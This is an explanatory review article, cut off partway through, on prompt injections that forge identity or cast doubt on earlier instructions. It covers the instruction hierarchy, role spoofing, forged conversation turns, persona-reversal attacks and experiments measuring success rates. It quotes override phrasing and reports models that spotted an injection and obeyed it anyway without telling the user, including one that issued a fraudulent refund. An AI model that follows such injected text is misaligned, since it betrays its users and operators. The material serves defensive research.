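# Prompt injections that target a model's identity or its confidence in earlier instructions

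## How an agent ranks its instructions, and how injected text interferes

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece from everything written so far and adding it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, to act over several steps. Its work requires it to read text by strangers, who can include instructions in that text. A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make the model follow instructions that the people entitled to instruct it did not give.

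The simplest prompt injection is an order, but two other kinds rely on a false claim. In an identity claim, the attacker tells the model who it is or who is speaking to it. In a doubt claim, the attacker tells the model that an earlier instruction, or work it has already done, is wrong, outdated, finished or void. The attacker doesn't have to ask the model to disobey anyone, because a model that accepts either claim can go wrong while still trying to follow its instructions.

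### One stream of tokens

The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions, also supplies most of the text the model reads. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In the latest release of every agent, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the characters. The share was this low partly because the test prompt was only 21 characters long, but a 1,000-character prompt would still make up about 3% of the smallest of those inputs and under 1% of the largest. The rest of the captured text consisted of rules of behaviour, descriptions of tools, facts such as the date and the working directory, and a little text identifying the agent by its name, product, maker or underlying model. So an agent gets part of its idea of what it is from the same input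 that contains its other instructions and the user's prompt.

An agent's input begins with the system instructions and the user's request, and grows as the agent works to include the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tokens mark where each message starts and what role it has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure but no linguistic content.

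A role is a label that marks the source of a piece of input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five: system (OpenAI itself), developer (the business that builds an application on the model), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (the output of a program, including a fetched web page). Terms vary between companies. In presenting its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic lists three "principals" whose wishes the model should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its interface, and the end users. Here, "operator" means the business that deploys the agent, and "system instructions" means whatever the operator or the model's maker sets in advance.

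A role label does not prove who wrote the text under it. Chen and Yao (2024), in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, point out that a model cannot check whether text attributed to a role came from that role. Labels and authorship can also differ in legitimate software. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, the coding agents from Google and Alibaba, put some of their own text into messages labelled as the user's, and sometimes insert a short assistant reply that the model never generated. OpenAI lets developers send prewritten assistant messages like these, and defines the user role partly as a catch-all for data. So even in ordinary use, a model receives "user" text that no user typed. Role confusion is the error of treating text as if it came from a role other than the one on its label.

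### The instruction hierarchy

Labels help only if the model has a rule for using them. The usual rule, the instruction hierarchy, goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that models often gave an application developer's instructions the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, which they compared to an operating system running every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of access, and Wallace and colleagues proposed levels for instructions, with system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's earlier outputs, and then tool outputs.

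Under this scheme, the model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues called such an instruction aligned. For example, if a system message sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the model should comply with both. A misaligned instruction either contradicts a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to it, and the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both kinds. They treated every instruction in text from web browsing and other tools as misaligned, although they acknowledged that a web page can contain harmless instructions, such as an invitation to click for a sports score.

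Later statements of the rule keep the order but differ on the lowest ranks. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks system first, then user, conversation history and tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system first, then developer, user and tool, and adds that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher one. OpenAI's Model Spec, however, gives assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text no authority.

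In the hierarchy described here, tool results have no authority, so the model treats them as information rather than commands. This is safer for an agent that reads web pages than giving tool results the lowest rank. A lowest-ranked instruction still applies when it conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, and many injected requests contradict nothing the user or operator wrote. An instruction without authority applies only if someone who has authority delegates some to it.

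The Model Spec also sets out how a model should get from the text in front of it to the instructions that count. It first collects the candidates: everything in the Spec itself, plus all unquoted plain text that gives instructions in system, developer and user messages. It then drops a candidate in three cases:

- the candidate conflicts with the wording or the intent of a higher-ranked instruction;
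- a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant;
- the model suspects that it is a mistake.

All this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target that the company's production models do not yet fully meet.

### A web page with an extra sentence

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about the history of a lighthouse. Somebody has added a one-sentence request to the page for any AI system reading it to finish with a short poem about the sea.

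The harness sends the model the system instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The model generates a call to the browser. The harness runs the call, appends the text of the page to the stream under the tool label, and runs the model again. The model now computes its answer from tokens that include both the user's request for a summary and the page's request for a poem. Both are English sentences that ask for a piece of writing, and formally they differ only in their labels.

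A model that applies the hierarchy must first decide whether the sentence is a directive, which can depend on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes an email that is plain data in one context but in another implies a directive to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. The lighthouse sentence is clearly a request. The model must next identify its source, which is whoever edited the page. Their text reaches the model through a tool, so it has no authority. Finally, the model must check whether anyone has delegated authority to the page. The user asked for a summary of the page and did not ask the agent to do what it says. The model should therefore treat the poem request as information about the page, which it may mention to the user, and should not write the poem.

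If the user had asked the agent to follow the steps on the page, that request would have given the page some authority. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an intruder has altered them to include turning off two-factor authentication. In that case, the assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm. People often ask agents to follow installation guides and tickets, so the model has to judge which steps fall within what the user intended.

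The lighthouse sentence is an indirect prompt injection because it arrives in content the agent retrieves. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the text, such as a customer trying to get a sales assistant to sell a car for one dollar. Pasted text falls between the two. In a Model Spec example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers. That line is labeled as user input, but the user probably never read it. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary, not run the search, and ask whether the user meant to request it.

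### Commands, identity claims and doubt claims

The person who wants the poem can do several things that work better than asking politely. The earliest that researchers documented is a plain command to ignore previous instructions. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed that simple handcrafted inputs could misdirect GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They studied goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its hidden instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes how an attacker uses a field meant for ordinary input to enter an order to disregard what came before, followed by a new task.

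A bare command is an open request to break the instruction hierarchy without a reason, so a model trained on the hierarchy has something definite to reject. Claims about the model's identity, or claims that cast doubt on its earlier instructions, come with a reason to comply that would usually be a good one if it were true.

| Class | What the attacker asserts | What would follow if it were true |
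| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity claim about the model | It has another name or persona, or a "true self" that its instructions suppress, or its instructions were meant for another system | The instructions do not apply to this model |
| Identity claim about the speaker | The text comes from the user, the operator or the model itself | The text has that speaker's rank |
| Doubt claim about the task | The task is finished | The agent is free to take on a new one |
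| Doubt claim about an instruction | Someone has withdrawn, replaced or updated it | The agent should drop it |
| Doubt claim about the work | What the agent did is faulty | The agent should redo or undo it |

Comparing the table with the Model Spec's procedure shows which rule each claim exploits. Later messages from the same source replace earlier ones, and a model may set aside an instruction that looks like a mistake. An attacker can imitate these exceptions by writing on the lighthouse page that the user has changed the request or that the request contained an error. The imitation fails if the model considers who is speaking, because only the user, or someone ranked above the user, can withdraw the user's request. For this reason, a doubt claim about an instruction often appears with an identity claim about the speaker.

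Chen and Yao built an attack from this pair of claims. They appended a forged exchange to a user's prompt, in which the assistant appears to have answered already and the user appears to move on to something else. The forged speakers are identity claims and the apparently completed task is a doubt claim, though the text need not state either one. One variant imitated the target model's special tokens, and another used only everyday words for the two speakers, so a filter for special tokens would not catch it. In tests on public web interfaces, they reported a mean success rate of 92% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. That rate is weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism is still of interest because the forged exchange worked without any order to ignore the original task.

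Attacks written outside research also combine these claims. Wallace and colleagues printed a sample from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break each other's prompts. Within a few lines, its writer marks the earlier instructions as out of date, announces a system upgrade and gives the model a new role as guardian of an important system. Other catalogues list the types of attack separately. The one for *AprielGuard* (2025), a model that screens the inputs and outputs of other models, has entries for commands to ignore instructions, forged turns and spoofed system roles.

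People who aren't attackers use all of these wordings too. Operators routinely tell models who they are, since a persona (the name, manner, values and self-description that a model presents) is a normal part of a product. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicts between system and user instructions, includes among its wordings for the legitimate side a system message that makes a rule part of the assistant's identity. Its wordings for the user's side include a notice that the system instructions have changed.

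Doubt about finished work is even harder to rule out. When a coding agent's tests fail, the tool output reports a fault in its work, and the agent should believe it. The hierarchy allows this because tool results can provide information. But it doesn't help the agent tell true reports of faults from false ones, so the agent has to check the work. The agent doesn't need to check a web page's claim that the user has withdrawn an instruction, because a web page has no authority to withdraw it.

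### Jailbreaks

"Jailbreak" is the usual name for a user's attempt to get a model to produce content it should refuse, such as a phishing email. This is a separate problem from prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack on the safety behaviour trained into a model, and note that it often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which make a malicious request look benign, from prompt injections, which make ordinary input look like a system-level instruction.

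For agents, the more useful distinction between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections is who is harmed and by what action. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is normally the victim of an indirect prompt injection, and the injected action may be one the agent performs every day, such as forwarding an email, which is fine when the user asks for it. Training a model to refuse harmful content does not obviously help against these injections, because the content is harmless and only the source of the instruction is wrong. Both kinds of attack can use new personas, so a study of persona jailbreaks may hint at how models respond to injected identity claims, though it does not measure that response.

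### What changes when the model can act

The consequences of an injection depend on what the application lets the model do. In one of Chen and Yao's examples, an attacker turns a translation request into a false weather report, which could mislead a user who does not read the target language. The running example in Wallace and colleagues is an assistant that can read, send and forward email, so reading a single malicious message could lead it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model makes the same error in both cases, but with the email assistant the harm occurs before anyone has looked at the output.

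Opening a web address looks more innocent than sending mail, but it can also leak private data. The Model Spec describes a user who gives an income and a social security number and asks about a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that recommends an instant check at a web address with both figures written into it. Opening that address would send them to whoever runs the site. The page's text looks like helpful advice, so a filter for commands would miss many injections of this kind. OpenAI asks models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to seek confirmation before a consequential action when the origin of an instruction is unclear.

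### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report such failures as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. The rate depends on who or what judges success. Wallace and colleagues, for example, searched the output for a fixed phrase in one test and had GPT-4 judge whether the model had followed the injection in another. They also scored resistance rather than attack success, so 90% on their scale corresponds to an attack success rate of 10%.

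A low success rate can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) therefore proposes treating the rate as the probability *p* that a given attack works, and taking roughly 1/*p* as the number of attempts that makes success almost certain. That number is too low. If attempts are independent, 1/*p* is the average number needed for a first success, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, fifty attempts give the attacker about a 64% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 149. Real attempts are seldom independent. The same text may fail against the same model every time, while an attacker who revises the text after each failure can succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

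## Experiments that set one instruction against another

A published ranking of instructions describes how a model is meant to behave. To find out what it actually does, researchers give it two instructions that can't both be followed in the same reply, such as one asking for distances in kilometres and one asking for miles, and count how often it follows each.

A single count like this is hard to interpret because sources differ in several features at once. An operator's policy has the system role, comes at the start of the input and reads like a policy. If the model follows a line from a web page instead, a difference in any of those features could be the cause. The better experiments therefore keep the wording of both instructions fixed and change one feature of the delivery at a time.

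The table below uses made-up numbers to show how this works. In every row, the rival instruction is a user message that asks for miles and names no source.

| Role of the kilometres instruction | Position | Stated source | Replies in kilometres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | First | None | 30% |
| User | Last | None | 70% |
| System | First | None | 40% |
| User | First | Operator policy | 55% |

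Compared with the top row, moving the instruction to the end adds 40 points, presenting it as operator policy adds 25, and sending it in the system role adds 10. The system role helps a little, but not enough to offset the disadvantage of coming first, so the system message still loses 60% of its conflicts. A researcher who tested only that message might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the system role.

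The percentages mean little unless the researcher swaps the contents of the two instructions, because a model may write kilometres out of habit whatever anyone asks. The researcher also has to give each instruction alone, to make sure the model can follow it.

### Position, role and label

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios of this kind for *Position, Role or Label?*. Each scenario has a task and up to five mutually exclusive instructions. The instructions cover which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an output, what order to take three steps in, or whether to carry out a restricted action. In one scenario, each of five instructions specifies a different way to capitalise the same field names. A program rather than another language model checks which instruction the reply followed.

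The instructions come from five sources: the operator's policy, the repository's configuration, a plain user message, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. The policy and the configuration share the system message, or the developer message on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The saved note arrives as a labelled user message.

Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight (downloadable) models: five from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5, and two gpt-oss models. The Qwen models ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer ("thinking"), while the gpt-oss models always reason. The resulting 26 set-ups produced 1,887,356 scored replies. The percentages below are rounded and, unless stated otherwise, cover only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

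| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First line wins, both lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, each line in its own message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of sending the operator's line in the system or developer message instead of a labelled user message, tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

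In all 26 set-ups, models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines when both were in one message. When the same lines arrived in separate messages, the rate at which models followed the first line fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 set-ups they followed the later line more often. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how agents behave, since agents receive instructions over a series of messages.

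In an agent's input, a tool result normally comes after the system message and the user's request. This position alone gives injected text an advantage on the Qwen models. When experiments paired conflicting instructions from the user, a tool and a memory note in both orders, Qwen 3 models followed the later instruction 69% to 89% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 60% to 81%, compared with 51% to 58% for gpt-oss models. The source still had some effect when order was balanced. The larger gpt-oss model followed the user over the tool result in 69% of their conflicts, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, run without thinking, did so in 53%.

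The task's position also matters. Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the model may read an instruction after the task as a correction to it. They did not test that explanation, but it is relevant to claims that cast doubt on earlier instructions, because those claims usually reach the model after the task.

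The most surprising result is that, in tool and file tasks, models followed the operator's line less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same text, with the same label, came first as a user message. This happened in all 26 set-ups. One possible reason is that the chat formats of all three families put the tool definitions in the system or developer turn, so moving the line there also puts it beside a list of tools. The drop didn't appear in any set-up for format tasks, which offer no tools for the task itself. But ordering and refusal tasks do offer tools, and on gpt-oss the developer role raised the operator's share there by 19 to 26 points, so closeness to the tool definitions can't be the whole explanation.

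Qwen 3 followed the operator's instruction 20 to 48 percentage points more often when it came last, but even then followed it most of the time in only three of ten set-ups. Qwen 3.5 wasn't tested this way because it doesn't accept late system messages.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its instruction hierarchy, which is likely why the operator did better on those models. This isn't established, though, because the family has only two models and uses a different chat format. The operator's advantage is also less certain than the table suggests. Some gpt-oss replies took no action, and counting every usable reply lowers the operator's share from 76% to 51% on the larger model and from 63% to 35% on the smaller. Laddha and colleagues also tested 50 scenarios that placed each line inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. In those scenarios, the operator's share on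 gpt-oss was 15 to 30 points lower than with the bare lines.

Stating the ranking explicitly helped, especially with thinking on. When each line had a priority number and a rule gave precedence to the lower number, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the rule in 76% of replies without thinking and 95% with it, counting only replies that followed one of the lines. But when replies that followed neither line counted as failures, no model reached 95% with just two priority levels.

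An agent can also face more than two conflicting instructions, and results for pairs do not determine what it will do then. A model that splits every pair evenly could still always choose the middle one of three. Laddha and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results for pairs to forecast conflicts among three or five instructions. Accounting for where the task stood improved the forecasts in every set-up.

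The instructions were plain and mostly one line long, and none was an attack. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote them, and the researchers reviewed them. A model trained against injections might treat a suspicious line differently, and the study included none of the closed models that many commercial agents use.

### Formal roles and social cues

Laddha and colleagues gave each source one fixed label, or none. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared formal roles with labels that carry social weight. They tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks with contradictory demands, such as English or French, capitals or lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They combined each task with six pairs of demands and gave each demand in a pair priority in turn, which produced 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer version of each prompt with more context.

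The models met a demand 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one. When the system message contained one demand and the user message contained its opposite, Qwen2.5-7B obeyed only the system message in an average of 10% of replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30%, GPT-4o in 41% and GPT-4o mini in 46%. The highest share in any condition was 64%, for GPT-4o on the short prompts when the system message included an instruction to always follow the demand.

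Some of these failures had little to do with which instruction had more authority. When both instructions appeared in a single user message, in varying order, all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer. An injected request that matches such a preference has an advantage regardless of its authority.

Geng and colleagues then put both demands in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. One pair set a chief executive against an intern, another a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, and a third a large majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, against a minority. Since a reply can satisfy neither demand, they used the ratio R₁/(R₁ + R₂). R₁ is the share of replies that meet only the demand with the higher standing, and R₂ is the share that meet only the other. In the conference version of 2026, Geng and colleagues report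 this ratio for three models:

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

In every row, the social cues score higher than the formal roles. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies from the text used in their initial training, and that these may influence behaviour more than the roles added in later training.

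The social and role tests are hard to compare directly because they handled the order of the instructions differently. The social tests varied both the order of the demands and which one had the higher standing, so a cue with no effect would score about 50%. The executive cue had little effect on Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the executive. Only the majority cue scored well above 50% on all three models. In the role tests, the system message always came first, in a message of its own. Laddha and colleagues found that newer Qwen models often fail to follow an early message whatever its role, so the low scores for the system role may partly reflect position.

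Order could matter in the social tests too. Geng and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude obeyed the majority's demand in 76% of replies in one order and 31% in the other.

Even so, a few unsupported words naming a source noticeably changed GPT-4o mini's behavior. An attacker who makes a claim about who is speaking relies on the same effect. However, the study put its claims in a user message, so it does not measure how much influence they would have in a tool result.

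### Requests that fit the user's task

An attacker seldom needs to force a choice between two instructions. A model can write the summary a user asked for and also add the attacker's link. In 2026, Dave Fisher posted trials on the forum LessWrong that compare injections like this with ones that force a choice. The trials, which have not been peer reviewed, included a little over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. They followed up an earlier finding, from measurements inside models, that writing style determines the role a model assigns to text.

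In the main test, the user asks about the weather, and the tool result contains the forecast plus an injected request for a nonsense phrase. A calm request to include the phrase somewhere in the answer succeeded in 85 of 96 attempts (88.5%). A calm request to answer with only the phrase succeeded in 33 of 96 (34.4%), and a loud, insistent version of the second request succeeded in 37 of 96 (38.5%). Fisher concluded that the scope of the injected request matters and that its tone matters little.

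Each of those percentages is based on 96 attempts, not 5,000, which fits Fisher's description of six attempts per condition on each of sixteen large models. The 54-point gap between the two calm requests is too large to be due to chance. But the request for a replacement also included a command to ignore the user's question, which is the kind of command that hierarchy training targets. Some of the gap may come from that command rather than from interference with the user's task.

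The evidence on tone is weaker. The 4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the attempts were independent, and repeated attempts on one model are not fully independent. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of tone. An early version of the scoring also counted a model as compromised when it quoted the phrase while refusing, which Fisher corrected by rescoring the saved replies.

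In Fisher's other test, wording mattered a great deal. The model acted as a support agent with a refund tool and a rule to issue refunds only when the customer's ticket justified them. The injected text in the ticket asked for a $500 refund. Twelve of the sixteen models tested made the fraudulent refund at least once. Over all sixteen, the injection succeeded in 34 of 144 attempts:

- 1 of 48 when the request was a polite aside;
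- 24 of 48 when it was a calm note presented as coming from the system;
- 9 of 48 when it openly overrode the refund policy.

Fisher suggests that models catch attacks that are openly presented as rule-breaking. That could explain why the open override did worse than the calm note, but not why the polite aside almost never worked. The calm note also included a claim about who was speaking, which may have helped it, but confirming this would require a version that changes only that claim.

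Fisher also kept the wording the same and changed who the request appeared to come from. Claude Opus 5 never followed the replacement request in a tool result, but followed it in all six attempts when it arrived as a user message. Fisher then tried role spoofing, in which an injection imitates a more trusted speaker. The request stayed in the tool result, surrounded by fake markers for a new user turn, and the model followed it in two of six attempts. With markers imitating another company's chat format, it did so in five of six. Six attempts per condition are too few for precise rates.

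Model size predicted resistance poorly. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, resisted all 90 attempts, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, failed to resist 80. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, however, the larger models resisted better.

An injected request can also be consistent with one task but undermine another. *The Confidence Vulnerability* (Phan, 2026) tested AI systems on fabricated medical papers that contained injected requests to leave out the authors' conflicts of interest. Phan self-published the study and wrote it with help from AI models. Its main part has about 350 runs across 17 model configurations, but some conditions have only two runs, too few to compare individual models.

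A follow-up of about 251 runs on five models, with five to ten runs per condition, used the same paper but varied the justification for the request. On Claude Haiku 4.5, an appeal to protect researchers from harm succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and an appeal to editorial policy in 7 of 20. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1 of 40 and 0 of 40. Gemini 3 Flash Preview followed both versions in all ten runs Phan reports for each. The clear difference in success rate between the two appeals therefore comes mostly from Haiku 4.5.

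The user's question had a broader effect. When Phan asked how trustworthy the paper was instead of asking for a summary, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking disclosed the hidden conflicts in all 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview called the paper fictional in 19 of 20. The change did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which accepted the paper as trustworthy in all 11 runs. A model can summarize a paper without mentioning conflicts of interest, but omitting them defeats the purpose of assessing its trustworthiness. This fits Fisher's result, though the new question may also have prompted a more critical reading.

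### Mistaken source or knowing compliance

Conflict experiments can show which cue a model follows, but not why it follows an injected line. It may have misattributed the line to the user, or it may have identified the source correctly and complied anyway. These errors need different remedies, because marking sources more clearly could help with the first, but in the second the model has already identified the source.

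Most replies don't acknowledge that the instructions conflict. In a keyword search by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92% of decided replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Geng and colleagues found acknowledgements in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-70B acknowledged conflicts most often, but in those replies it obeyed the user's demand more often (38%) than the system's (31%).

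A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more than its reply. Fisher found that the largest Qwen 3.5 model identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials, never told the user, and complied 39 times. It must have recognised the injection and still complied in at least 15 trials, because there were only 24 in which it had not identified it. From its reasoning, Fisher concluded that the model was guessing what the tester wanted. A nonsense phrase makes a test easy to recognise, so some of the measured success rate may reflect guesses about the test. MiniMax M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials, told the user in 32, and complied in only five. Phan reports a case similar to Qwen's, from a condition with two runs, in which Gemini 3 Flash Preview described the instruction as a jailbreak in its reasoning and then followed it to avoid causing harm.

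Changing which instruction a model follows does not show what information it had either. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a follow-up to the work by Geng and colleagues, tested whether adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations would make it follow system messages more reliably. The pattern increased compliance with whichever instruction the model already seemed inclined to follow, whether it came from the system or the user. Random patterns also increased compliance.

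## Experiments on claims about who the model is

Operators usually address their instructions to a particular assistant. A shop might tell a model that it is Ada, the shop's support agent, and that Ada issues refunds only when a ticket justifies them. A model's idea of what it is comes partly from its input, so a later passage might convince it that it is a different assistant. The refund rule would still be in the input, but the model might no longer think the rule applies to it.

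The hypothesis is that text can change the model's persona, and that the new persona changes which instructions the model follows. Experiments support the first part fairly well. The second part is harder to test because a passage that describes a new persona usually also tells the model, openly or by example, how to behave. The model may be following those directions as it would follow a request for shorter sentences.

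### Personality questionnaires

In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured personas with three questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory, and one taken from a larger collection of test statements from Anthropic.

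The researchers first used a system message to give the model a persona, such as a highly agreeable tutor. The model then filled in a questionnaire that scored each trait from 1 to 5. Next, the researchers added a user message meant to reverse the persona, and the model filled in the questionnaire again. In their own method, this message was a block of other questionnaire items, already answered with the opposite of what the persona would say. They left the system message unchanged, and the block did not tell the model to become anyone else.

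They measured the change with a shift score:

score = 100 / (4*n*) × Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ))

Here *n* is the number of traits the attacker wants to move, and *d*ᵢ is +1 for a trait to raise and −1 for one to lower. The 4 is the largest possible move on a scale from 1 to 5. If the attacker tries to lower only agreeableness and it falls from 4.5 to 1.5, the score is 75%. Movement in the wrong direction counts as zero, so random variation can only push the score up. Scores of a few percent are therefore little evidence that an attack worked.

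The table gives rounded shift scores on the Big Five Inventory for four kinds of added text.

| Model | Unrelated filler | Adjectives and metaphors for the opposite persona | Open order to play the opposite persona | Items with answers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 4% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 35% | 32% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 3% | 74% | 77% |
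| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 17% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 23% | 81% | 70% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2% | 13% | 71% | 71% |
| ChatHaruhi | 7% | 9% | 38% | 45% |

GPT-4o completely ignored an explicit order to adopt a new persona, but reversed its answers when given example answers in that persona. A defence that looks only for commands to become someone else would have missed the method that worked. On Llama 4 Maverick, the explicit order worked better than the examples. Sandhan and colleagues describe example answers as the strongest method on most models, but in their results it ranks first in only 10 of the 24 combinations of model and questionnaire. Several methods they borrowed from the jailbreak literature did about as well.

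They also tried to show that the effect is more than in-context learning, the ordinary way a model picks up patterns from examples in its input. Unrelated text had almost no effect, as the table shows. They say the same of adjectives, but the 35% figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is not negligible. In another test on four models, ten items about extraversion with consistently introverted answers produced the largest shift. With random answers the score fell to between 10% and 40%, and with items about a related trait to between 1% and 10%. But pattern copying would also require relevant questions and consistent answers. The supplied items have the same format as the test, so these results fit pattern copying at least as well as a change of persona.

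When the attack targeted only extraversion, other traits changed with it, and the correlations were much stronger than in people. The correlation was 0.94 between openness and extraversion, compared with 0.43 in studies of humans, and −0.96 between openness and neuroticism, compared with −0.17. The answers may reflect a single overall shift away from a pleasant, competent helper more than changes in five separate traits.

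An attack that changes a model's questionnaire answers may not change its actions. Sandhan and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour with scenarios in tutoring, mental health support and customer service. Human annotators and GPT-5 rated the replies of four models, and their ratings agreed well (correlation 0.87). The attack succeeded at most about 30% of the time on the two more vulnerable models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, compared with questionnaire scores of 75% to 96%. These scenarios still tested only text replies. A support agent that sounds cold and careless may still refuse every unjustified refund, and the experiments did not give a model a tool and a rule about when to use it.

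### Which identities a model accepts

A model can be wrong about which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that gave models a false identity in the system message, in wording close to that used by the same models' web interfaces. The models typically shifted their preferences towards the identity they had been given. The shift tended to be larger when that identity was Claude, possibly because models that were more confident of being Claude favoured it more, or because models that already favoured Claude were easier to convince. The paper also tested whether models would correct a questioner who named the wrong model family, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave confused answers. A model that is confused about its identity has little basis for rejecting a false claim about it.

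In 2026, researchers disputed whether models hold on less firmly to an identity that contradicts itself. In experiments on both sides, researchers gave a model an identity in the system message, showed it several alternatives, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each. One identity equated the model with its weights (the numbers that training produces), another with its character, and another with the single conversation it was having. The first set of experiments included one contradictory identity, a version of the weights identity with conflicting statements mixed in, and models consistently rated it lowest. The proposed explanation was that a coherent description gives a model a simpler basis for predicting what text comes next.

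A follow-up experiment tested contradictory versions of six identities in 4,200 trials on five models. On average, the models still rated every coherent identity higher than its contradictory version. But models that started with a contradictory identity gave it their highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 did so every time, while GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude Opus did so less often. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, and sometimes explained them away when the identity was its own.

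The two findings are compatible. Models seem to dislike switching to a contradictory identity, but often keep one they already have. If this also applied to injected text, it would favour the operator, whose description of the model comes before the attacker's. But the follow-up reported no error bars, and rating hypothetical switches is very different from resisting a false claim in the middle of a task. A model may also rate its current identity highly just because that identity is in the system message, where its instructions come from.

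### The direction that encodes the default persona

Self-descriptions and ratings depend on what a model writes about itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the persona in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Subtracting one average point from another gives a direction in that space.

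Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters. They wrote five system prompts for each character and asked every character the same 240 questions. The models also answered these questions as themselves. The researchers took the average activations of these default replies, subtracted the average over the characters that the models had fully adopted, and called the result the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis shows how much its activations resemble those of the default assistant.

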